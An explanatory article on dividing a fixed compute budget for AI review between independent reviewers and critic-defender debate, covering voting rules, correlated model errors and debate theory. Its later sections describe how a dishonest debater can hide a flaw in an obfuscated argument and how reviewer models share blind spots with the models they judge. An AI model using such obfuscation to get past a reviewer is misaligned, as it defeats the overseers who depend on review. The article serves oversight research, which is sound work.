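# Independent reviewers or a critic and a defender: how to spend a fixed compute budget on AI review

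## Two ways to spend a review budget

AI review is the use of language models to check a piece of work, such as a code change, a mathematical proof, a scientific paper or another model's answer. Every model run uses computation, so anyone who sets up a review with a fixed compute budget has to decide how to divide it. They can use several independent reviewers, each a single model run that examines the work and reports on it without seeing the other reports. Or they can set up an argument in which one model attacks the work and another defends it.

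*More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) describes a typical review job. The reviewer was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It received a bug report about Django, a Python framework for building websites, and a copy of Django's code with a proposed fix already applied. It could read files, run commands and write its own tests, but the experimenters withheld the official fix and the tests they would later use to score the proposed one. The reviewer had to return a verdict of pass or fail, along with feedback and a list of findings.

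A finding is a specific problem that a reviewer reports, and it may be real or false. A defect is a real error in the work. Either the list of findings or the verdict can be right while the other is wrong. For example, if a patch has four defects and a reviewer finds one and rejects the patch, the verdict is right, but a programmer who fixes that defect still has three left. A reviewer can also reject a bad patch because of a false finding and miss all of its defects.

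Mathematics has a similar gap between the answer and the work behind it. For *ProcessBench* (2024), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues had experts check model-written solutions step by step for the earliest error. Of the solutions to Olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH collection that reached a correct final answer, 51.8% contained a faulty step. Those flawed solutions are good enough for someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right, but not for someone who wants to publish the proof.

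### The two arrangements, and a mixture

Independent reviewers are model runs that each get the same work in a separate context, with nothing the other reviewers wrote. Each writes its report before reading the others, so it can't anchor on what another reviewer wrote. A rule then combines the reports. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) built a system of this kind to check long mathematical arguments, which they cut into numbered steps. For every defect it claims, a reviewer must give a description, the step numbers, a severity and a quotation as evidence. In one example, step 3 of a solution was the claim that every root of a certain polynomial except 1 had absolute value below 1. The reviewer pointed out that in the simplest case the polynomial factors as (r − 1)(r + 2), which has a root at −2.

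A critic-defender exchange runs in sequence. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a version on programming and logic problems:

1. A proposer writes a solution.
2. A critic reads the solution and takes a position, agree or disagree.
3. Both make speeches in two rounds. Within a round, neither sees what the other is writing.
4. A judge, in this case a weaker model, reads the problem, the solution and the speeches, and rules the solution correct or incorrect.

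The critic was free to agree, so no model had to argue for a position it had not chosen. The shortest version drops the replies and gives the judge only the solution and the critic's opening.

The critic can also attack a review instead of the work. In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) had one model review a code change and a second model criticise the review. The two then exchanged replies until they agreed or reached five rounds. There was no judge to step in when the critic gave in too easily. In one case the reviewer approved a change, the critic raised a real concern, and the reviewer replied confidently without citing any code. The critic gave in, and the bug was left out of the final review. To fix this, Qiu and Gill separated two kinds of disagreement. If the critic cites code that contradicts a finding, the reviewer revises the finding. If the critic objects without such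 code, the reviewer must find code that settles the matter.

Many systems combine the two arrangements by having independent reviewers propose findings and other model runs try to refute them. GitHub sells such a service, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*. In GitHub's example, a reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product was missing. A checking reviewer could open a file outside the proposed change and see that the app already handled missing products, which gave the system a reason to drop the warning. A stage that only refutes can remove false findings, but it can also discard real ones by mistake, and it can't recover a defect that all the first reviewers missed.

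Deliberation is a looser mixture, in which reviewers first report independently and then discuss their findings until they agree on one report. Wang, Singh and colleagues built a version in which a moderator decides who speaks next but never sees the work under review. They feared that a moderator with access to the work would form its own opinion and silence dissenting reviewers by not letting them speak. A finding stays in the report if a majority of the reviewers endorse it, or if one reviewer raised it and nobody contested it.

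### Two things called debate

The voting methods in this family go back to Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They had a model answer each question 40 times and took the most common final answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on a set of grade-school math word problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) had proposed the adversarial approach four years earlier. Two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, a judge can rule correctly on questions they could not have answered alone. The game was meant for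 training models, and a trained system can answer without debating, so a review that runs a debate on every code change departs from the original purpose.

A third line of work is also called debate but has a different structure. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), Du, Li and colleagues had several copies of a model answer a question alone, then read each other's answers and update their own over a few rounds until they settled on a common answer. This round-table debate has no judge, and no agent is assigned to attack. Du and colleagues found that the models were fairly "agreeable", and that prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers.

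*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) formalizes round-table debate. Each of N agents first answers alone. In each of T rounds, every agent sees its neighbours' previous answers and gives a new one, and at the end the agents usually vote. If T is zero, this is a majority vote among independent agents, so round-table debate is independent review with discussion added. In debate before a judge, a party that has taken no side makes the decision, and Elasky and colleagues treat it as a distinct method for that reason. An experiment in which round-table debate fails to beat voting is weak evidence about a critic and a judge, and success with either method doesn't show that the other works.

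### Measures

Suppose a reviewer examines 100 code changes. Forty contain exactly one defect each, and the other sixty are sound. The reviewer rejects 42 changes and reports one finding for each. Whenever it rejects a faulty change, its finding is the actual defect.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Sound changes | 12 | 48 | 60 |

Recall is the share of real defects that the review finds, here 30 of 40, or 75%. Precision is the share of reported findings that are real defects, here 30 of 42, or about 71%. The false-positive rate is the share of sound items that the review wrongly flags, here 12 of 60, or 20%. Verdict accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, here 78 of 100 (30 defects found and 48 sound items passed), or 78%.

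Accuracy can be misleading, because a reviewer that approved every change in this example would score 60% without finding a single fault. Balanced F1 avoids this problem by taking the harmonic mean of recall on faulty items and the share of sound items left unflagged. With 75% and 80%, it is 2 × 0.75 × 0.80 / (0.75 + 0.80), or about 0.77. A reviewer that approves everything or rejects everything gets zero. Zheng and colleagues chose this measure for their benchmark because it balances excessive criticism against missed errors. Elasky and colleagues use a similar measure, macro-F1, which averages the ordinary F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". In the example, that also gives about 0.77.

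A single score can hide a gap between a reviewer's precision and its recall. When Wang, Singh and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 alone, its balanced F1 was 73.7 out of 100, but its precision was 81.7% and its recall only 62.5%. Most of the steps it flagged were faulty, but it missed more than a third of the faulty steps.

Findings are harder to score than verdicts. The places in a code change without a bug can't be counted, so a false-positive rate for findings has no obvious denominator. Researchers divide the work into units, such as the steps of a proof, or use precision, recall and ordinary F1 instead. They also need a list of the real defects. Qiu and Gill compared model reviews with the comments that human reviewers had left on 100 real code changes, so a model got no credit for finding a bug the human had missed.

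### Rules for combining reports

Most combining rules set a threshold for how many reviewers must object before an objection counts. With five reviewers, union sets the threshold at one, so the report keeps a finding if any reviewer raised it. Majority vote sets it at three, and the strictest rule sets it at five, so every reviewer must raise the finding. A veto is the counterpart of union for verdicts. It rejects the work if one reviewer, or a small fixed number, objects. If one objection is enough, acceptance must be unanimous.

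Suppose two of the five reviewers report the same missing check and vote to reject the change, while the other three see nothing wrong. Taking the union of all findings keeps this one, while a majority vote drops it. The change is rejected if any single reviewer can veto it, but accepted if the majority decides.

Raising the threshold can only remove findings from the report, so neither recall nor the number of false findings can rise. Precision usually improves, because several reviewers are more likely to notice the same real bug than to invent the same false one. Correlated errors, which reviewers share more often than they would if they erred independently, weaken this effect. Probability theory has formulas for how much each rule gains or loses. Union results need particular care in reporting, because extra reviewers can raise recall while adding many false findings. *What Moves the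 Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), which pools repeated readings of code by union, gives the false-positive rate beside every recall figure.

Votes on a verdict are easy to count because every "reject" is the same answer. Findings written in free text are harder to count, because two of them may describe one bug in different words or two bugs in similar words, and someone has to decide which. Wang, Wei and colleagues restricted their method to questions with a fixed set of answers for this reason, though they thought it could extend to open text given a good test of whether two answers agree. For findings, that test is often another model call. Some systems skip counting and hand everything to a model. In MARS, a design that Qiu and Gill used for comparison, three reviewers each return a decision, a confidence score and a justification. A meta-reviewer then reads all three along with the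 work and makes one decision using its own judgment rather than a fixed threshold.

### Counting the budget

A comparison is budget-matched if both arrangements have the same limit on calls, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), money or waiting time. Arrangements matched on one of these may differ on the others.

Calls are the easiest unit to count. In Choi and colleagues' scheme, a vote among five agents takes five calls, and adding two rounds of debate brings the total to fifteen. Du and colleagues compared a debate among three agents with a majority vote among three. The debate used at least twice as many calls, so their comparison doesn't show whether using the extra calls for more votes would have helped as much.

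An argument can use more tokens than independent reviews with the same number of calls, because each turn has to read the turns before it. Suppose the work is 10,000 tokens long and every report or speech is 1,000. Four independent reviewers read and write a total of 44,000 tokens. A critic, a defender, a second speech from the critic and a judge also take four calls but use 50,000. The gap grows when the speeches are long compared with the work. If the work and each report or speech are 2,000 tokens long, the totals are 16,000 and 28,000.

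Whether a jury of models or a single judge uses less of the budget can depend on whether the budget is set in tokens or dollars, because models differ in price. Wang, Singh and colleagues compared three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, with a single Claude Opus 4.6. The three copies and their discussion used far more tokens than one judge would, but cost 15.6% as much as Opus. They cost 8% as much when a final model call merged their reports in place of the discussion.

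Independent reviewers can all run at once, so the wait is about as long as the slowest one takes. A defender has to wait for the critique before answering it. Two reviews can use the same number of agents and take about the same time but differ widely in cost, as they do in the service that Pogorelec describes. Its Lite tier has four reviewers and filters their findings by vote, and its Balanced tier has three reviewers and one checker. Both take about four minutes at the median, but in GitHub's tests the median Lite review cost $0.19 and the median Balanced review cost $1.18.

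Some papers count agents, which is less precise than any of these measures because an agent can run many times. Qiu and Gill present their exchange as leaner than MARS because it needs three agents, including the one that writes the code, while MARS needs five. But their reviewer and critic can go up to five rounds over a single version of the code, which takes about ten calls, while one round of MARS takes four.

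## What probability theory says about pooling independent reviews

Suppose a piece of work has ten defects and ten false points, which look wrong but are sound. A reviewer finds each defect with probability p = 0.3 and reports each false point with probability q = 0.1. On average, one reviewer reports three defects and one false point, for a recall of 30% and a precision of 75%. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the rules for combining reviews work.

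### Union and majority over findings

A union of k reviewers misses a defect only if all k of them miss it. If they err independently, the chance of that is (1 − p)^k, so the union's recall is 1 − (1 − p)^k. By the same reasoning, each false point enters the report with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. Five reviewers have a recall of 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%, and they include 41% of the false points. Their combined report contains about 8.3 defects and 4.1 false points, so its precision is 67%.

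A majority vote among five reviewers keeps a finding if at least three of them raise it. For a defect, the chances that exactly three, four or five reviewers raise it are 13.2%, 2.8% and 0.2%, which add up to about 16%. For a false point, the total is about 0.9%.

| Rule | Recall | False points reported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 30% | 10% | 75% |
| Any one of five (union) | 83% | 41% | 67% |
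| At least two of five | 47% | 8% | 85% |
| At least three of five (majority) | 16% | 0.9% | 95% |

A majority vote of five reviewers uses five times as much compute as one reviewer and finds about half as many defects. Each reviewer misses a given defect 70% of the time, so a defect gets 1.5 votes on average, and a majority requires three. Adding reviewers makes this worse. With 25 of them, a majority vote finds fewer than 2% of the defects, and experimenters have measured a similar drop with AI reviewers. Requiring only two votes out of five gives higher recall and precision than a single reviewer.

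Taking the union of the reviewers' findings has diminishing returns. In the example, the second reviewer adds 2.1 new defects and 0.9 new false findings, the fifth adds 0.72 and 0.66, and the sixth adds 0.50 and 0.59. From the sixth reviewer on, a new finding is more likely to be false than real, and someone has to check it.

In *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, Nielsen and Landauer (1993) fitted the union formula to data from people looking for design problems in eleven user interfaces. The average chance that one person found a given problem was 0.31, close to the invented p above, but it varied a lot with skill. Among three groups who examined the same banking system, the fitted chance was 0.21 for non-specialists, 0.38 for usability specialists and 0.58 for usability specialists who also knew that kind of interface. By the formula, it takes four non-specialists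 to find as many problems as one person from the last group. Someone with a fixed compute budget for AI review has a similar choice between several reviewers that each use little compute and one better reviewer that uses more.

### Majority over verdicts

The standard argument for majority voting is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives it in modern form. The theorem applies when a group votes on a question with two possible answers, and each voter independently has the same chance, above one half, of being right. Across odd group sizes, the majority's chance of being right then rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty.

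If three independent reviewers each have accuracy a, their majority verdict is right with probability a³ + 3a²(1 − a). When each reviewer is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78.4% of the time and a majority of five 83.7%. When individual accuracy is below one half, adding reviewers makes the majority less accurate. At 40% individual accuracy, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and a majority of five 31.7%.

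This is why majority voting can improve verdicts but fail on findings, even with the same reviewers. A reviewer with 30% recall misses 70% of real defects, and each miss in effect counts as a vote that the defect doesn't exist. The same reviewer may still judge most changes correctly, because it needs to notice only one defect to reject a faulty change.

A third vote can't change the result if the first two reviewers agree, and at 70% accuracy they disagree only 42% of the time. Running the third reviewer only after a split gives the same 78.4% accuracy with an average of 2.42 calls instead of three, though the reviews can no longer all run at once.

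A close vote is weaker evidence than a clear one, however large the panel. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that 14 independent advisers, each 70% accurate, produce a correct majority 93.8% of the time. When the vote splits 8 to 6, the majority is right only 84.5% of the time. If both answers were equally likely at the start, that figure depends only on the margin, so two advisers who agree are also right 84.5% of the time. Even accurate panels often split. With 20 advisers who are each 90% accurate, at least two votes fall on each side about 61% of the time, yet the majority is almost always right.

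The warning about accuracy below one half applies only to questions with two answers. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026) reports an experiment in which a small model answered more than 12,000 questions with up to ten options each. Its 128 answers to each question were divided into 16 groups, and each group cast one vote. The best group was right 35.8% of the time, but the vote among all 16 was right 40.7% of the time. When wrong votes are split among several options, the right answer can win without a majority. In an accept-or-reject review, all wrong votes go to the same verdict, so the right verdict needs a majority to win.

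### How many objections to require

Condorcet's theorem gives each voter a single accuracy, but a reviewer can err in two ways, by accepting faulty work or by rejecting sound work. Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019), in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, show that the theorem's prediction can fail as a result. For a large group to get both kinds of case right, the share of votes it requires to reject a piece of work must lie between the individual false-positive rate and the individual detection rate, and the one-half threshold used in majority voting often lies outside that range.

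For example, suppose 40% of changes are faulty, and each reviewer rejects 40% of faulty changes and 10% of sound ones. Each reviewer is then right 70% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9), so Condorcet's formula predicts that a majority vote of five will be right 83.7% of the time. The actual accuracy is 72.2%, and it falls towards 60% as the panel grows, because the majority of a large panel accepts nearly every change. The threshold for rejection should lie between 10% and 40% of the votes. If two rejections out of five are enough to reject a change, accuracy rises to 81.6%.

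The same logic applies to findings, so in the opening example the threshold should lie between 10% and 30% of the reviewers. If 25 reviewers examine that work and a finding needs five votes to be accepted, recall is 91% and precision is 90%.

With a small panel, the best threshold also depends on how common faulty work is and how harmful each kind of error is. Before any review, the odds that a change is faulty are 40 to 60 in the example, or 0.67. Each rejection multiplies the odds by the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, here 0.4 / 0.1 = 4. Each acceptance multiplies them by the chance of accepting a faulty change divided by the chance of accepting a sound one, here 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67. The panel should reject the change if the final odds are higher than the harm from a false alarm divided by the harm from a miss.

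One rejection and four acceptances bring the odds to 0.53, and two rejections and three acceptances bring them to 3.2. If both errors are equally bad, rejecting the change is justified only when the odds exceed 1, which takes at least two rejections. The table gives the best threshold for five such reviewers under other conditions.

| Share of changes that are faulty | A miss costs as much as a false alarm | A miss costs ten times as much |
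|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 5% | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

A veto by one reviewer makes sense when faults are common and misses do a lot of harm. If a miss did twelve times as much harm as a false alarm and 40% of changes were faulty, the best policy would be to reject a change even after five acceptances, because acceptances from reviewers this weak would be too little evidence that the change was sound.

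Marshall and colleagues advise groups to require fewer votes when danger is rarer, which looks like the opposite of the table's first column. In their model, each individual has adjusted its caution to the base rate and the consequences of errors. When danger is rare, an individual raises the alarm only on strong evidence, so it detects less than half of the real cases, and each alarm is stronger evidence of danger. The table instead holds the reviewers' error rates fixed. Telling an AI reviewer to object only when it is certain may change both error rates, so anyone who changes the prompt should measure them again before choosing how many votes to require.

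### When reviewers miss the same defects

All these formulas assume that the reviews are independent, which separate contexts don't guarantee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "a tempting mistake" to treat votes as statistically independent just because the voters never influenced one another. Voters who have never met can still share misleading evidence or a way of thinking. For AI reviewers, the shared influences include the work under review, the prompt and any overlap in their training.

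The simplest common cause is that some defects are harder to see than others. If each reviewer in the opening example instead finds five of the defects with probability 0.6 and never finds the other five, average recall is still 30%. But because the reviewers mostly find the same defects, five reviewers together now find only 49% of the defects instead of 83%, and adding more reviewers can't raise that above 50%.

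A majority vote now finds 34% of the defects instead of 16%, because each reviewer catches the visible ones more than half the time. The best rule can therefore differ between two sets of reviewers with the same average recall, depending on whether their findings are spread across different defects or concentrated on the same ones.

Real defects do differ in this way. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, four evaluators watched the same four videotaped test sessions and found 93 problems between them. Of these, 20% were found by all four evaluators and 46% by just one. If the evaluators had been equally skilled and independent, and the problems equally visible, the 20% share would imply that each evaluator caught about two thirds of the problems, and only about 10% of the reported problems would have had a single finder.

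Hidden defects also undermine a simple way to decide whether to add another reviewer. Nielsen and Landauer estimate the total number of defects from the first two reviews. Their method divides the average number that two reviewers find together by the average number that one finds, then subtracts the result from 2 to get the chance that one reviewer finds a given defect. Dividing one reviewer's average by that chance gives the total. In the original example, one reviewer finds 3 defects and two find 5.1, so the estimated chance is 0.3 and the total is 10, both correct. In the changed example, two reviewers find 4.2, so the estimated chance is 0.6 and the total is 5. The review looks nearly complete when half the defects are still there, because overlap between reviewers can't reveal a defect that none of them can see.

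### The effective number of votes

A common summary of shared error is the effective number of votes, k/(1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of reviewers and r is the average correlation between two reviewers' errors. The formula comes from survey statistics. Averaging n independent measurements divides the variance by n. Averaging k measurements with an average correlation r divides it by the effective number, so they are as good as that many independent ones. The effective number falls from k when r = 0 to one when r = 1. As k grows, it approaches 1/r but never exceeds it, so at a correlation of 0.4 even a thousand reviewers count for less than 2.5 independent ones.

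Repeated runs of one model can be perfectly correlated. In a pilot on short Python programs, *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) called Claude Haiku 4.5 three times at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness. The three verdicts were identical every time, so the second and third calls added no information.

Different models share errors too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Five of the models were already equivalent to 1.96. The majority was right 72% of the time, while a simulation with independent votes predicted about 94%. When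 all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% predicted for independent votes.

The best single model scored 71.8%, so the panel gained almost nothing over it. But it takes labelled examples to know which model is best. The average model scored only 67.5%, so a buyer without labelled examples would still have gained about 4.5 points by using the panel instead of picking a model at random. Many of the sentence pairs were also ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" may have been reasonable readings that most annotators didn't choose. Ambiguity doesn't explain all of the shared errors, though, because the nine models were still worth only 2.67 independent votes on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. Kohli warns that correlations may differ in code review, where the output is less like a label.

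The effective number of votes describes the variance of an average, and it leaves out several things that matter to someone buying reviews:

- It contains no accuracy. If each reviewer gives the right verdict only 40% of the time, more effective votes make the majority worse.
- It doesn't fix the result of a majority vote. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) points out that the accuracy of three voters also depends on how often all three are right together, and correlations between pairs don't settle that.
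- It doesn't fix the recall of a union. In the example with five invisible defects, r is 0.43 and a union of five finds 49%. If the chances of discovery vary smoothly instead (following a beta distribution with the same mean and the same r), five reviewers find 57%. With a hundred reviewers the first figure is stuck at 50%, while the second reaches about 86%.

Even so, correlated errors limit how accurate a large panel can be. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, analyse voters who each make an error when a hidden score falls too low. Part of that score is common to all the voters. The majority's error doesn't fall to zero however many of them vote, because when the common part is low enough, most of them err at once. By their formula, if each voter is 70% accurate and the correlation between hidden scores is 0.4, the majority's accuracy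 can't exceed about 80%, whereas with independent voters it would approach 100% as the panel grew.

### How much models' errors overlap

The largest measurements come from multiple-choice tests. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used the published answers of 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face and 71 models on another called Helm. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. On Helm, the answers matched 60% of the time, while random wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance.

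Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed on more of their errors. The more accurate two models were, the more their wrong answers coincided, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and, where known, architecture. A different brand name also doesn't guarantee a different model. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

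These percentages can't serve as r in the formula for effective votes, because they measure how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. That matters for voting among many options. In an accept-or-reject verdict, two wrong reviewers always agree, so the relevant measure is how often both are wrong about the same item.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAPA, a measure that corrects for a different problem: two accurate models often agree merely because both are usually right. If each is 90% accurate and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions. CAPA takes the agreement in excess of what chance and the models' accuracy would produce, and divides it by the maximum possible excess. It counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probabilities that the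 models give to each option. A score of 0 means that two models agree as often as independent ones would, and the maximum score is 1.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this, since similarity rose only slightly on harder questions. The researchers warn that the trend could undermine juries of models. Both this study and Kim and colleagues' tested models on multiple-choice questions in 2025, so neither establishes how often two of today's models miss the same bug.

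Mixing model families seems to help somewhat, but the size of the benefit varies. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to judge product labels for online shops. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. With those values, the formula gives a limit of 1.9 independent votes within a family and 2.9 across families, so mixing families added about one vote. The full panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, and it beat every individual judge. The difference was much smaller in Kohli's panel, where the correlation was 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them, and the most similar pair was a Claude model and a Gemini model, which come from different companies. The safest course is to measure how much the reviewers' errors overlap on a sample of the actual work.

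A reviewer can share blind spots with whoever produced the work as well as with other reviewers. Kim and colleagues had a strong model mark other models' answers by comparing them with its own. It tended to overrate weaker models because it marked an answer as correct whenever both had made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues found that judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test. If a model wrote the code under review, five more runs of that model may all miss what it missed.

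### Matching findings

One reviewer may write that a function crashes on an empty list, and another that the caller never checks the length of its input. Usability researchers use the term "matching" for deciding whether such reports describe the same defect. Hornbæk and Frøkjær (2008), in *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions*, noted that matching had received little attention, although most comparisons of evaluation methods depend on it. Hornbæk also worked on an alternative view in which matching helps people make sense of the problems and there may be no single correct way to do it.

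Matching errors affect each rule differently. If a strict matcher fails to link two reports of the same defect, a union keeps both and the reader gets a duplicate, but a rule that requires two votes counts only one for each report and discards both. In the opening example, requiring two votes out of five gave a recall of 47%. If the matcher links two reports of the same defect only 80% of the time, recall falls to about 41%.

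A loose matcher makes the opposite mistake and merges findings that are different. If two reviewers raise different false points about the same function and the matcher merges them, the merged finding has two votes and passes. Under a union, merging two real defects can remove one of them from the report. If they need separate fixes, the programmer may then repair one and consider the finding closed.

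Matching errors also affect the estimate of how many defects remain. In the opening example, two reviewers have 0.9 defects in common on average. If the matcher recognizes only 80% of these, the pair seems to have found 5.28 distinct defects instead of 5.1. Nielsen and Landauer's method then gives a total of 12.5 defects instead of 10, and the buyer would pay for more reviews to look for defects that don't exist.

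Matching findings also uses some of the budget. Five reviewers with four findings each produce 20 findings, and comparing each one with the other reviewers' findings takes 160 comparisons. A single model call can read all 20 and group them, but one bad grouping then affects several votes.

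## What theory says about an exchange between critic and defender

A critic-defender exchange uses the reasons that reviewers give for their findings, which union and majority voting ignore. If a critic says that a function crashes on an empty list, a defender can point to the line that rules out empty lists, and a judge can read that line. The argument for spending compute on such an exchange is that a judge who looks only at the disputed point may reach the right answer with much less work than one who checks everything.

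### How an argument narrows a dispute

Irving and colleagues hold that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, and illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a million. Checking her directly means testing every number. Instead, Bob asks her to state the count below 500,000 as well. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob picks that half. Alice then splits it again. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge does only one test and some addition, but Bob has to know at every step which half is wrong.

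A dispute about code can be narrowed in the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a critic who says that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The defender traces the function on that input, and the critic disputes one library call in the trace. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the production system runs a different version. A judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the change.

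The critic has to establish only one flaw, however many good points the defender has made. This rule suits a proof, where one false step breaks the argument, better than a conclusion drawn from many pieces of weak evidence. Irving and colleagues therefore propose that debaters state their confidence in each point, and that a weak point count as a flaw only if the debater who made it claimed too much confidence in it.

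An exchange also works better when both sides commit to a position early. Irving and colleagues had an honest player and a liar take turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge, a small image classifier. With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the players chose the six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of games if the liar had to name a false digit at the start, but 74.4% if the liar did not have to name one.

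Irving and colleagues also proved a theorem about debates between perfect players. A judge who can do only a polynomial amount of work (an amount that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) can use such a debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE is thought to be far larger than the class of problems such a judge could settle by checking one player's evidence. But the theorem puts no limit on the players' computation, so it doesn't show how to spend a fixed compute budget.

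### Players with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed that gap for some problems. In its simplest protocol, one player writes out every step of a computation, the other names a step it believes is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the computation has T steps, an honest player does on the order of T log T work and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge consults human judgement a fixed number of times, however large T is.

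The result depends on strong assumptions. A patient human must be able to check the whole argument step by step, and the first player must write it all out. Both players must predict human judgement accurately, and the judgement that settles the dispute must be correct.

If human judgements vary, the theorem also requires that a small shift in the probabilities of the individual judgements shift the probability of the final answer by at most K times as much. The number of judgements then grows with K². Even for K = 1, the published protocol has the judge draw about 20 million samples of the disputed step, though this number stays the same as the work gets longer.

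Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits that a judge has to read. If a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough. For a circuit of about a million gates, the defender writes out a million values, but the judge needs to read only 23 bits, 20 for which gate the critic disputes and three for that gate's claimed output and its two inputs.

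These theorems minimize the judge's work, which makes sense if the judge is a person and the players are cheap to run. In AI review with a fixed compute budget, the critic, the defender and the judge all share that budget. A defender who writes out every step does about as much work as one full check.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates they ran between people on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew contained an error, though neither could locate it. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated-arguments problem and couldn't fix it.

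The product x of two large primes is a simple example. A quick test shows that x isn't prime, but there is no known fast method for finding its factors. A dishonest player claims that x is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges and says that no range contains a factor. At least one of those claims is false, but the critic can't tell which without factoring x. Bob's method from the prime-counting game fails here because it requires knowing which range to pick.

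To the judge, an honest defender of a long, correct argument looks much the same as a dishonest defender of a long, flawed one. In both cases the defender says that every step is very probably fine, and the critic says that there must be a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust such an argument only if checking steps at random would expose a flaw. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the judge checks 50 at random. If a single wrong step ruins the argument, the judge has a 5% chance of finding it. If the argument fails only when at least 100 steps are wrong, the judge has an over 99% chance of finding at least one of them.

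Code reviewers face a similar situation when a test shows that a large change is broken but nobody can find the faulty line. They know enough to reject the change but can't tell the programmer what to fix.

The 2023 protocol avoids obfuscation because the defender writes everything out. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out, the version that a human could check may be far too long to write, even when the model's own reasoning is short. In prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead change the critic's job:

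1. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability for each one. He doesn't have to find the flaw.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits that subclaim, and the process repeats.
4. In the last round, human judgement settles the remaining question.

Alice earns more the further off Bob's probability is, provided she correctly says whether it is too high or too low. Suppose she makes five subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each an 80% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, where he is off by 20 percentage points. If she hides the flaw among five subclaims again, he is off by about four points in the next round, so hiding a flaw earns her very little.

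Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if an honest Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, she can expect a positive payoff against any Bob. They also prove that for any dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who keeps her average payoff low using computing power comparable to hers. The computing power he needs includes a factor that grows eightfold with each extra subclaim per round, so each round can have only a few subclaims.

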